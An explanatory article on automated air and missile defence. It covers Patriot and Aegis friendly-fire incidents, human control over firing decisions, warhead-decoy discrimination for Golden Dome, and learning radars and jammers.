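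The Army has since taught crews that Patriot can be wrong and shown them how to question its classifications. It has also added oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer and that soldiers still left these jobs before mastering them. Errors like those of 2003 also recurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script. Patriot adapts mainly through such software upgrades, and each one can change behaviour that operators have learned to expect.

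### Rules written before the fight

Aegis connects a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Much of its adaptability comes from doctrine statements, which are rules that the crew write before a fight and the captain approves. Paul Scharre, who played a leading role in US policy on autonomous weapons, discusses Aegis in *Army of None*. A doctrine statement has an "if" part, which describes a kind of track, and a "then" part, which tells the system how to respond. An invented example might read:

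*If a track comes from the east, flies below 300 metres, closes faster than 250 metres a second, is within 30 km and gives no friendly IFF reply, then engage it.*

The crew also choose how much of the engagement to automate. In manual operation, operators carry out the steps themselves. In semi-automatic operation, the computer works out how to engage a target and a person orders the shot. At a higher level, the computer prepares almost everything, but a person must still give final approval. At the highest level, called Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that meets the chosen conditions unless somebody intervenes.

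Aegis is more flexible than Patriot's automatic mode, which Hawley describes as mostly all or nothing. An Aegis captain can allow automatic fire at fast, low-flying objects coming from the direction of a hostile coast and require approval for everything else. Crews can also switch these rules on and off as the situation changes.

This flexibility makes the system harder to test. Ten statements that a crew can switch on or off separately have 1,024 possible combinations, and the crew can write new statements at sea. But each statement is explicit, so an officer can read it and work out which tracks it covers. That is much harder with a rule that a computer has learned from data. Even so, if the IFF equipment fails, every friendly aircraft in range will meet the condition "no friendly reply".

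### Two cruisers, 36 years apart

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft. The airliner climbed along a commercial route and transmitted a civilian code, but the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still directed at the airport and had picked up another aircraft there. Crew members also reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis system recorded a steady climb. Nobody on the airliner answered the ship's radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off the captain authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

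Navy investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. They blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, which led people to interpret ambiguous reports as signs of one. The displays also made it harder to tell whether the airliner was climbing. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a smaller one and compare successive numbers. A later explanation is that the network had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a descending US aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received the US aircraft's data.

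The second case happened in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser *Gettysburg* was escorting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* while Houthi forces in Yemen attacked the group. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the group's ships and aircraft had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. Meanwhile, American jets were returning to the carrier.

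*Gettysburg* mistook two of them for enemy missiles and fired an SM-2 interceptor at each within about a minute. The first hit an F/A-18 that had been on a refuelling mission, and both crew members ejected and survived. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

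Two systems that could have helped the crew recognise the jets were unreliable. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that Link 16, the data network that lets ships and aircraft share tracks, had suffered regular outages for weeks. It also reports that the IFF system had failed repeatedly and that the strike group had done almost nothing about it. The Washington Times (2025) adds that operators who had just come on shift did not know about the IFF malfunction. *Gettysburg* had been in the area for only four days.

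Others in the group had correct information. A legal officer noticed that a contact others were treating as a cruise missile had blue tracks, which mark a friendly aircraft. Soon afterwards somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes after the first report of firing, according to Marine Corps Times. The group was able to stop an engagement, but that could not help the first jet once the missile was seconds away.

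According to Task & Purpose, a military news site, Navy investigators called the *Gettysburg* captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. The U.S. Navy's public summary cites too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion, and a lack of what it calls forceful backup, meaning people on the ship who would challenge a bad decision. It does not identify a doctrine statement that fired by itself, and a person made the decision to fire, as on *Vincennes*.

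On *Vincennes*, the ship's system had data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew misreported it. On *Gettysburg*, faulty equipment had made the picture less reliable, and better information on another screen did not reach the captain in time. Clearer displays might have prevented the mistake on *Vincennes*, but *Gettysburg* needed working identification equipment and a crew who knew when to distrust it.

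### What is a human veto worth?

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that human control over air defences has become meaningless in some situations. They examined human-machine interaction in four air defence systems that had shot down civilian or military aircraft. They say designers have left operators with a small but impossibly complex task, which they must do too quickly to deliberate. They also worry that governments now treat this arrangement as normal, which could weaken any future legal requirement for human control.

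Bode and Watts name three conditions for a meaningful decision. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture and had learned to trust the computer. At the critical moment, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case lacked a working knowledge of what "ready" would do. Bode and Watts want international law to require all three, along with a chance to abort an attack.

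Hawley puts more weight on expertise. He argues that crews should practise on hard cases until they know when to trust the system and when to look closer, and he regards a badly trained crew as little better than no supervision. But he also says that people are very poor at supervising automated systems, and that it is often unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. Similarly, Bode and Watts call strict training necessary but insufficient. They and Hawley disagree about further automation. Hawley accepts that an attack by many ballistic missiles at once requires it, and a crew that distrusts the computer too much in such an attack will let missiles through. Bode and Watts dispute that further automation is desirable or inevitable.

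*Vincennes* also gives supporters of automation a good argument, though it depends on the rule the computer follows. Fear would not have led a computer comparing altitude readings to mistake a climb for a dive, and a doctrine statement that allowed fire only at low, fast objects would have excluded Flight 655. But the airliner would have been a permitted target under a statement that allowed fire at any approaching aircraft that ignored radio warnings. The argument is also much weaker for the other three losses.

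| Aircraft | What the crew thought it was | Main source of the error | Would more automation have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | F-14 fighter | Crew misreported correct data | Probably, with a narrow rule for firing |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Broad criteria and a silent transponder | No, the computer made the wrong classification |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | False track and an ambiguous order | No, the battery was already in automatic mode |
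| US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missile | Poor identification and coordination, and the captain's judgement | Unclear, because a computer would have relied on the same faulty equipment |

A simple calculation helps to explain when a veto is worth having. If a system wrongly selects a friendly aircraft with probability *p*, and the operator catches a fraction *c* of those errors, the chance of a wrongful shot is

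p × (1 − c)

An operator who catches 90 per cent of the errors (*c* = 0.9) reduces wrongful shots tenfold. But *c* depends on what the operator can see and how long they have to look. An operator who sees only the computer's conclusion has almost no basis for disagreeing with it, so *c* will be close to zero even if they are conscientious. A voice link to headquarters, a flight plan or another ship's track can raise *c* because these sources may not share the first system's error.

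This favours spending money on independent information before adding another approval button. It also suggests that commanders should decide in advance what a crew may do when the information fails. If IFF is down, for example, they could narrow the conditions for firing or close a sector to friendly aircraft. Either step would have military drawbacks, but the crew would not have to decide what to do in the last minute. A veto that the operator can't use intelligently may even do harm, because it lets everyone else assume that somebody is checking.

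### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Two incidents in this war have drawn attention to the same problem, though we can't yet learn much about automation from either. In March 2026, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that it was investigating (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*).

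Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles after the jets appeared on local radar. If so, a pilot launched the missiles, not a ground battery as the wording above could suggest. The case would then belong more with mistaken identity in general than with automatic air defence.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (CBS News) reports Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", a phrase the Pentagon now intends to use instead of "friendly fire". Iran's Revolutionary Guards say, without offering evidence, that the United States struck its own jet deliberately. *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident*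 (Pavithran, 2026) notes that Central Command has not released the sequence of events or confirmed that a missile hit the aircraft. These accounts also do not describe what the attacking crew saw on their displays or how much of the targeting a computer had done.

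## Decoys in space and the automation of Golden Dome

Patriot and Aegis crews have to find a few enemies among many friendly aircraft. The main problem for a defence that works in space is discrimination, or picking out the warhead, because most of the approaching objects are harmless. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) releases its warhead together with a spent rocket stage, scraps of insulation and, if the attacker has prepared well, decoys.

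Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the system that defends the continental United States against ICBMs, has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a 1.4-metre spacecraft that steers into the warhead and destroys it by collision. Golden Dome, a much larger programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, may add interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile before it releases its warheads and decoys. That would avoid much of the decoy problem but leave so little time to respond that the general in charge plans to automate more of the firing as an attack grows.

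### Why a balloon flies like a warhead

Gravity accelerates all objects equally, whatever their mass. A balloon falls more slowly than a stone only because of the air, which slows a moving object at the rate

a = ρv²CA / 2m

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* is the object's speed, *C* depends on its shape, *A* is its frontal area and *m* is its mass. In air, a 1 kg balloon with the size and shape of a 1,000 kg warhead would slow down 1,000 times as quickly. In space ρ is practically zero, so neither slows down at all. The balloon stays on the warhead's path for the 20 to 30 minutes that a missile from North Korea to the United States would spend coasting through space.

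The air begins to separate decoys from warheads at an altitude of about 100 km. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, estimates that the atmosphere strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. An interceptor that strikes that late can protect a city or a base, but not a country. The American ground-based interceptors can't take advantage of this separation because they are designed to hit their targets above the atmosphere.

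The defence must therefore rely on how the objects look to its sensors. Radar measures how strongly each object reflects its signal and how the object moves, and infrared sensors measure its heat. The kill vehicle sees each object only as a point of light until a few seconds before impact.

### The attacker chooses last

In *Countermeasures*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) examined an earlier version of this defence. Public information was all they used, and it was enough because the United States was so close to deployment that it had already selected its sensors and interceptors. They warned that any attacker would do the same analysis more thoroughly.

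The attacker's advantage comes mostly from timing rather than skill. A defence's designers must choose a radar frequency and an infrared band years before an attack, when they can only guess which decoys they will face. The attacker can then design decoys to fool those sensors. Sessler and colleagues expected attackers to have countermeasures ready before the United States could deploy even the first phase of its system.

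They described three ways to use decoys. The most obvious is to build replicas, which copy the warhead as closely as possible. An attacker can also make every object look slightly different, including the warhead, so that none stands out. The third method, called anti-simulation, disguises the warhead as a decoy. For example, the attacker can put the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon and release it among many empty ones. Radar waves bounce off the metal, so radar can't show which one holds the warhead. A warhead might still warm its balloon, but the attacker can paint the empty balloons so that sunlight heats them to a range of temperatures.

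Britain reportedly used a similar method on its Polaris submarine missiles. Its Chevaline system hid warheads and heavy decoys in balloons, released them among many empty balloons, and gave the decoys small thrusters to offset drag in the upper atmosphere.

If the defence can't discriminate, it has to shoot at everything. Sessler and colleagues imagined ten missiles carrying two nuclear warheads and 500 decoys against a defence with 250 interceptors. Even if every interceptor destroys the object it aims at, the chance of stopping both warheads is

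(250/502) × (249/501) ≈ 0.25

At least one warhead would get through three times out of four.

One objection to the study is that it sets no clear upper limit on what an attacker can build. Its physics is hard to dispute, but the skill of a particular attacker is much less certain. A balloon that works on paper may tear or fail to inflate when a missile releases it in space, and North Korea has not yet demonstrated countermeasures in a long-range test. But US intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that countries developing long-range missiles could have simple countermeasures by the time they flight-tested the missiles, and that Russia and China would probably sell the technology. An attacker might also be able to conduct unobserved ground tests of a balloon that encloses a warhead.

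### The interceptors' test record

The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests of the ground-based interceptors since 1999. The Arms Control Association's *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance* gives 12 in 21, and the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, counted 12 in 19 as of 2021. The sources evidently disagree about which tests to count and which to call successes, but the success rates range only from 55 to 63 per cent.

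The defence can compensate for a mediocre hit rate by firing several interceptors. If it fires four, each hits with probability 0.55 and their failures are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent. The panel of physicists expects the United States to fire four or five at each object it can't rule out as a warhead. Firing more interceptors doesn't help if all their kill vehicles mistake the same decoy for the warhead. These mistakes are not independent, because the kill vehicles share a design and much of their data.

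The tests provide little evidence about this risk. When a test included decoys, the agency made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Only two tests used a target with the range of an ICBM, and no test up to 2021 included complex countermeasures. The results show that a kill vehicle can often find and hit an object of known brightness at a closing speed of many kilometres a second, but not that it can reject a decoy as bright as the target.

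A test in March 2019 was somewhat harder. According to Janes' *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*, the Missile Defense Agency fired two interceptors at one target. The first destroyed the re-entry vehicle, the shell that carries a warhead. The second then had to search the debris and, finding no other re-entry vehicle, selected another object. But debris is easier to sort than decoys designed to confuse a sensor.

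Tests are scarce and simple partly because each costs $200 million to $300 million and a public failure is embarrassing. *Missile Defense System*, the latest annual assessment by the Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E), finds that the interceptors can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided that all supporting sensors are available. The office also warns that adversaries are developing new threats faster than the agency can build targets and computer models to represent them. The agency has stopped funding a simulation of the whole system, which the office considers necessary to fully assess how well the system works.

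The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* is blunter and calls discrimination unsolved. It adds little independent support because it closely follows the wording of the physicists' study and one of that study's leaders also works with the Union.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose the defence uses a classifier, a program that takes the measurements of an object and either flags it as a possible warhead or ignores it. One warhead flies with 20 decoys. The classifier flags the warhead with probability 0.95 and each decoy with probability 0.1, and the defence fires two interceptors at each flagged object. On average it will fire

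2 × (0.95 + 20 × 0.1) = 5.9 interceptors

If better decoys raise 0.1 to 0.5, the figure rises to

2 × (0.95 + 20 × 0.5) = 21.9 interceptors

The defence fires 16 more interceptors than before but is no more likely to hit the warhead. At about $70 million each, the extra interceptors cost $1.1 billion. The table also includes perfect decoys, which the classifier flags as often as it flags the warhead.

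| Chance of flagging each decoy | Average interceptors fired per missile | Missiles that 44 interceptors can answer | Share of flagged objects that are warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 7 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 21.9 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 39.9 | 1 | 5% |

The averages also hide a risk, because twenty balloons of the same design will probably fool the classifier together or not at all. In the extreme case, if each decoy has a 0.1 chance of passing as a warhead, all 20 pass in one attack out of ten. The defence still needs an average of 5.9 interceptors per missile, but in that one attack it needs about 42 for a single missile, nearly its whole stock.

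Anti-simulation instead lowers the chance of flagging the warhead. If that chance falls from 0.95 to 0.5 and the chance of flagging each decoy stays at 0.1, the average number of interceptors used drops to 5.0. The defence then looks more efficient, but it fails to flag half the warheads.

A limit on the number of launches would still prevent one attack from emptying the silos. But an attacker who discovers the limit would know roughly how many convincing decoys it takes to use it up.

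### Why a classifier's accuracy does not carry over

The current kill vehicle compares its sensor readings with stored data on the warhead's expected appearance. A learned classifier would derive its rule from labelled examples, and might find differences between warheads and decoys that engineers would miss, such as a slight wobble or a slower rate of cooling. Engineers would measure its error rates on examples held out of training. As with any weapon test, those rates would hold only for objects like the ones tested, and an attacker has a strong incentive to send different ones.

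Let *f(d)* be the probability that the classifier flags a decoy of design *d*. A test measures the average of *f* over the designs that the defenders had available. The attacker looks for the design with the highest *f*, which can't be lower than the average and may be far above it. In the example, the defenders could honestly report a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and then face decoys with a rate of 0.5, even though the software hasn't changed. The attacker can find such a design without stealing the classifier, by training another one for the same type of sensor and trying decoys against it.

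There is also a limit that applies to every classifier, however clever:

P(flag a warhead) − P(flag a decoy) ≤ D

*D*, the total variation distance, measures how much the sensor readings of warheads and decoys differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the readings are statistically identical, *D* is 0, and a classifier that flags 95 per cent of warheads must also flag 95 per cent of decoys. More training can bring a classifier closer to the limit set by *D*, but only different measurements can raise that limit. A radar with finer resolution might do so, and the attacker can then try to lower *D* again with different paint, weights or spin.

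Defenders can train a classifier on simulated decoys designed to fool it. This would probably help, although Go programs trained in a similar way still lost to new attacks. Defenders will also have few real examples. An air defence may face hundreds of attacks in a war and improve after each one, but a defence against nuclear missiles has to work the first time.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

While a missile's engines are burning, it produces a bright plume and carries its warhead and decoys together, so an interceptor that reaches it in this boost phase doesn't need to pick out the warhead. But the phase lasts only three to five minutes, and a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time away from any given launch site. The defence therefore needs a great many satellites to keep one within range.

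The physicists' study estimates that defending against one liquid-fuelled North Korean Hwasong-15 would take at least 400 orbiting interceptors. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns out sooner and would require at least 1,600. For ten missiles launched almost together, the figures rise to about 4,000 and 16,000.

All these estimates assume that the interceptors fire almost automatically. If an interceptor travels at 5 km a second, a 30-second pause for human approval shortens its reach by 150 km. Requiring approval therefore makes boost-phase defence more expensive, because the owner must buy more satellites to fill the gap.

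Trump's order called for a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. But the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, wants to defend first against small attacks by states such as North Korea and against surprise attacks on American leaders. He plans to complete a first stage by 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems, and a second stage with newer technology by 2035.

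Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carried out the order. The two figures cover different systems and periods, so they don't directly contradict each other. The Pentagon has kept its design secret and refused to brief the CBO, which makes Guetlein's figure hard to check.

The orbiting interceptors are still prototypes. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* describes a four-stage competition among 12 companies, worth $3.2 billion. The companies must test components, build hardware that can go into space, and show that it works there and then as part of Golden Dome. All 12 had completed the first stage by August 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Costly Illusion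 of the Golden Dome*, Guetlein told Congress in April that he would not produce the interceptors unless they proved affordable in large numbers.

The programme has begun testing the software that will connect sensors to weapons. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports two large tests, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Guetlein called them very promising but gave few details, so outsiders can't tell whether they included decoys or false launches. Bigger tests will follow over the next year if Congress provides the money, but in September that funding was in serious doubt.

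### A setting that rises with the threat

Guetlein wants AI to combine data from all the sensors, choose the best weapon for each threat and check whether it worked. He said in August 2026 that operators would choose how much of this to automate, "from none to fully automated". In September he said that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop", with more automation as the threat accelerates.

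A single dial for the whole country is a more ambitious version of the modes on Patriot and Aegis. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support Golden Dome but think this description leaves out the hardest part. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system then takes on by itself, and which it refuses. They also ask what happens once an adversary learns what changes the setting.

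Guetlein's statements don't answer the first question. If a commander moves the setting, somebody is accountable, but that person has to act within the minute or so in which an orbiting interceptor must fire. If software moves it, the change can be fast enough, but the software must infer the threat from signs such as the number of launches, the amount of jamming and the loss of satellites. An enemy can produce most of these signs on purpose.

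An adversary could exploit the setting in two directions:

- It could fire cheap rockets and jam radars to push the defence into automatic operation, and then let it waste interceptors on decoys.
- It could do nothing unusual before a real attack, so that the setting stays low and the defence waits for human approval.

The second possibility is a problem for Guetlein's plan. A surprise attack on the country's leaders is one of his two priorities, and by definition it comes in what looks like peacetime, when people are supposed to approve every shot. For this kind of attack, either people must give approval extremely quickly, or the peacetime setting can't leave every decision to them.

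An adversary might find out what changes the setting. Secrecy would help prevent this, but the operators of such a large defence have to hold exercises, and rivals will watch how its radars and satellites behave in each crisis. Rivals could also stage small provocations and see what changes. It seems safer to assume that a capable rival will learn the rough rule, and to choose signs that are hard to fake. For example, the heat of a large rocket engine is hard to imitate without launching a large rocket, while jamming is easy.

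Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write the rules and practise them long before they need them. Their model is Israel's civil defence service, whose radars can trigger a public warning within seconds with no person involved. The example shows that rules written in advance can work at speed, but mistakenly launching an interceptor towards another country's rocket carries different stakes from sending people to shelters for no reason.

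Rules written in advance could limit each level of automation. An automatic setting could expire after ten minutes unless a commander renewed it, apply only to launches from one region, or release only a fixed number of interceptors. Officials would also need a rule for switching between levels. In April 2003, readying a Patriot launcher caused it to fire a missile at a false track, and raising Golden Dome's level of automation could likewise cause it to fire at every doubtful track in the system at once. Officials could apply the new setting only to tracks that appear after the change, although this would delay the response to an attack already under way.

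### Machine speed and strategic stability

The programme has a strong argument for automating boost-phase interception. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, approving shots at 100 missiles will take almost 17 minutes, and the missiles' engines will have stopped long before that. Officers also could not assign interceptors to missiles by hand, because each choice affects the others.

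The argument is weaker after the boost phase. Warheads then coast for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives a person enough time to approve the first interceptors and perhaps check the result before firing more. Even in the boost phase, a person could authorize the defense against a whole attack once and leave the individual shots to the computer.

Some supporters of automation add that rivals may give up human approval first. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article mainly about cyber conflict, argues that human review can then be both a safeguard and a disadvantage, and that it can exist in name only. The history of the Patriot missile system supports the latter point. But a slow missile defence fails differently from a slow computer network, and the article treats weapons as the harder case.

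Critics worry most that the system will shoot at the wrong rocket. Many interceptions of North Korean missiles would take place over China, and interceptors that missed could come down in China or Russia. Most large rockets are harmless, since countries regularly launch satellites and test missiles. If there are 300 such launches a year and the system mistakes one in 3,000 for an attack, it will make a mistake about once in ten years. If nobody attacks in that time, every alarm will be false. A person can catch the error when the setting is low, but the setting will be high in a crisis, when a mistaken shot is also most likely to look like the start of a war.

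A second worry applies even if the system never fires. A defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but the American Physical Society points out that it affects rivals at once. China fears that the United States could destroy most of its missiles on the ground and use interceptors against the few that survived. A larger and more automatic defence makes such an attack look more feasible, whether or not American leaders intend one. China can respond by building more missiles, and it appears to be adding hundreds of silos. Russia has developed weapons that avoid missile defences, including a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Sessler and colleagues predicted in 2000 that both countries would react in ways that made the United States less safe.

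The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that the same arsenals are the reason to build the defence. It credits missile defences with saving hundreds of lives or more in the Middle East, and notes that American intelligence expects North Korea to have 50 ICBMs by 2035. Those defences worked in combat, but mostly against shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads. In Iran's attack of April 2024, Israel and the United States stopped an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of the ballistic missiles that reached the defended area. That was a success because the warheads were conventional, but if they had been nuclear, the roughly 20 to 40 per cent that got through would have been catastrophic.

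The two sides disagree mainly about what Russia and China would do if the United States held back on missile defence. If they would expand their forces anyway, restraint gains little. If they are partly reacting to American interceptors, they will respond to each new layer of defence with more warheads and decoys. The evidence doesn't settle this, since both countries have several reasons to build missiles. But decoys are much cheaper than interceptors, so the attacker can usually afford to expand more easily than the defender.

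## Radars and jammers that learn against each other

A jammer and a radar can respond to each other hundreds or thousands of times a second, because each echo shows the radar whether its last choice of frequency worked. Both sides can therefore learn during a single flight, whereas an attacker who builds decoys for a nuclear missile may use them only once.

Engineers call a radar cognitive if it adjusts its transmissions in response to what it senses. Cognitive electronic warfare applies the same idea to jammers and to the receivers that identify enemy radars. Armed forces keep the details of working systems secret, so most public evidence comes from simulations and game theory. The theory suggests that an owner can guarantee which signals a learning radar will transmit, and roughly how often it will use each, even if nobody can predict the next signal.

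### How a radar learns to avoid jamming

Conventional radars often take their settings from fixed rules, lookup tables or an operator's experience, according to *Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar* (2026). A cognitive radar uses a loop instead:

1. It listens for interference and estimates its frequency, direction and strength.
2. It chooses a waveform, meaning the frequency, length and shape of the next pulse.
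3. It transmits the pulse and measures the echo.
4. It updates the rule that it used to make the choice.

*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a design that first sends closely spaced pulses to find the jammers' directions, then reshapes the radar's beam to leave gaps in those directions.

The usual measure of success is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio:

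SINR = echo power / (noise power + jamming power)

If an echo has a power of 2 units and the noise has a power of 1, their ratio on a clear frequency is 2, or about 3 decibels. If a jammer adds 7 units of noise on the same frequency, the ratio drops to 0.25, or about −6 decibels, and the radar may lose the target.

Many designs use reinforcement learning for the update. The program tries an action, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. It also has to retry frequencies that scored badly, because the jammer may have moved away from them. Each of these trials may waste a pulse, which matters if a missile is approaching.

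### From a threat library to learning in flight

A jammer that knows the radar's frequency can concentrate all its power there. IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* calls this spot jamming and contrasts it with barrage jamming, which covers many frequencies at once but is weaker on each. A barrage spread evenly over ten bands puts a tenth of the power into each. Changing frequency therefore helps a radar even against a jammer that can cover every band.

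Jammers on aircraft have traditionally identified the enemy radar and then looked up a countermeasure in a library that engineers prepared in advance. This fails when a radar's software can produce signals that are not in the library.

In July 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked companies to propose jamming equipment for its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012) reported. The equipment was for the attacking side, to protect American aircraft from air defence radars. During a flight, it had to pick out an unknown radar's signal from all the others, work out what threat the radar posed, create a jamming signal to counter it, and judge whether the jamming had worked.

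BAE Systems' *New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats* (2014) announced a contract to build a prototype in the second phase of DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures project. The third phase began in 2016 and brought the company's contract to $35.5 million, according to Iriarte's *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures project moves to Phase 3* (2016). These announcements describe the project's aims and funding but give no results against real radars.

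In the last of the four tasks, a jammer has to judge its success by how the radar's transmissions change, because it can't see the enemy's screen. A radar could exploit this by changing its transmissions as if it had lost the target while continuing to track it.

More recent projects adapt to different degrees. Lenta.ru's *Работу F-35 c боевым ИИ оценили по С-300* (2026), relaying a report by the defence news site TWZ, describes a basic level at which equipment records an unfamiliar signal and partly processes it for engineers to study later, which is offline adaptation. At the next level, the aircraft sends the data home in flight and gets an updated library back just as quickly. This is harder to classify as offline or online, because the change happens during the mission but comes from outside the aircraft. DARPA's programme aimed for online adaptation, with the aircraft working out its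 own response.

The same report covers a Nevada test in which an F-35 carried an AI model for identifying radars. Lockheed Martin, which trained the model, says it resolved ambiguous signals and shortened the pilot's decision time. Britain's Royal Air Force also applies AI to electronic warfare data, but UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare* describes this as decision support for commanders. India is seeking companies to build a jammer against radios that use AI to avoid jamming. The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios* reports that the jammer should cope with radios that change frequency 2,000 times a second.

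### What the simulations found

*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers. It simulates a radar that divides each pulse into four parts and picks one of three frequencies for each part, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible patterns. The jammer is at the target, 100 km away. The radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, and the goal is to keep its signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) at 3 decibels or more.

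The experiments used three jammers. The first picks at random from a fixed mix of patterns. The second copies frequencies from set positions in the radar's last two pulses. The third usually jams the frequency the radar used most in those two pulses, and otherwise the second most common.

Liu and colleagues compared their algorithm with two baselines. Exp3, a standard method for repeated choices, learns only from the score of the action it took. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the long-run score of every possible action. The new algorithm also models the jammer by counting what it did after each recent sequence of pulses. It then predicts the jammer's next move and favours patterns that would do well against it. The table shows how many pulses each method needed, with the time this would take in brackets.

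| Jammer | Exp3 | DQN | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix of patterns | 9,000 (9 s) | 40,000 (40 s) | 8 (0.008 s) |
| Copies set positions | Did not reach 3 dB | 200,000 (3 min 20 s) | 1,200 (1.2 s) |
| Jams the most-used frequencies | Did not reach 3 dB | 1.2 million (20 min) | 2,200 (2.2 s) |

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 100 km in about five and a half minutes. Against the third jammer, the DQN would still be learning when the missile arrived, but the opponent model would be ready almost at once.

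The opponent model can tell which frequencies the jammer used, and it faces a jammer whose rule never changes. A real radar might lack both advantages. The eight-pulse result is the least impressive, because the first jammer uses only two of the three frequencies and the radar learns to stay on the third. A jammer that detected this would need to block only that frequency.

Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it is far weaker than the simulated performance. It compares the radar with one that always makes the best response to the jammer's rule. If the radar estimates signal strengths perfectly, its average shortfall per pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

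2 √(H × ln 81 / N)

Here *N* is the number of pulses so far and *H* is the number of recent histories the jammer might react to. The formula gives a value below 1 only when *N* exceeds about 17.6 × *H*. If the jammer can react to both sides' last two pulses and has the same 81 patterns, *H* is 81⁴, or 43 million. The formula would then guarantee nothing until the radar had transmitted continuously for almost nine days. The evidence for the algorithm's speed therefore comes from the simulations.

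In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) added a step in which the radar recognises the type of jamming before it chooses a waveform. Their program distinguished noise, a single false target and a cluster of false targets with 95.45 per cent accuracy on simulated signals. Three older methods scored between 91.70 and 93.69 per cent, although the program's margins over them in the abstract don't match those in the results. The program has only three labels, so it would give one of them to any new kind of jamming.

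A deep Q-network (DQN) then chose the waveform. It earned 30 points for a pulse that escaped noise jamming and lost 100 for one that the noise covered completely. Its performance settled after about 600 rounds of training for each type of jamming. SARSA, an older learning method, took about 800 rounds to settle against noise and never settled against false targets. The jammers were predictable because they aimed at the frequency the radar had just used. A radar that always changed frequency by enough could have escaped the noise without learning.

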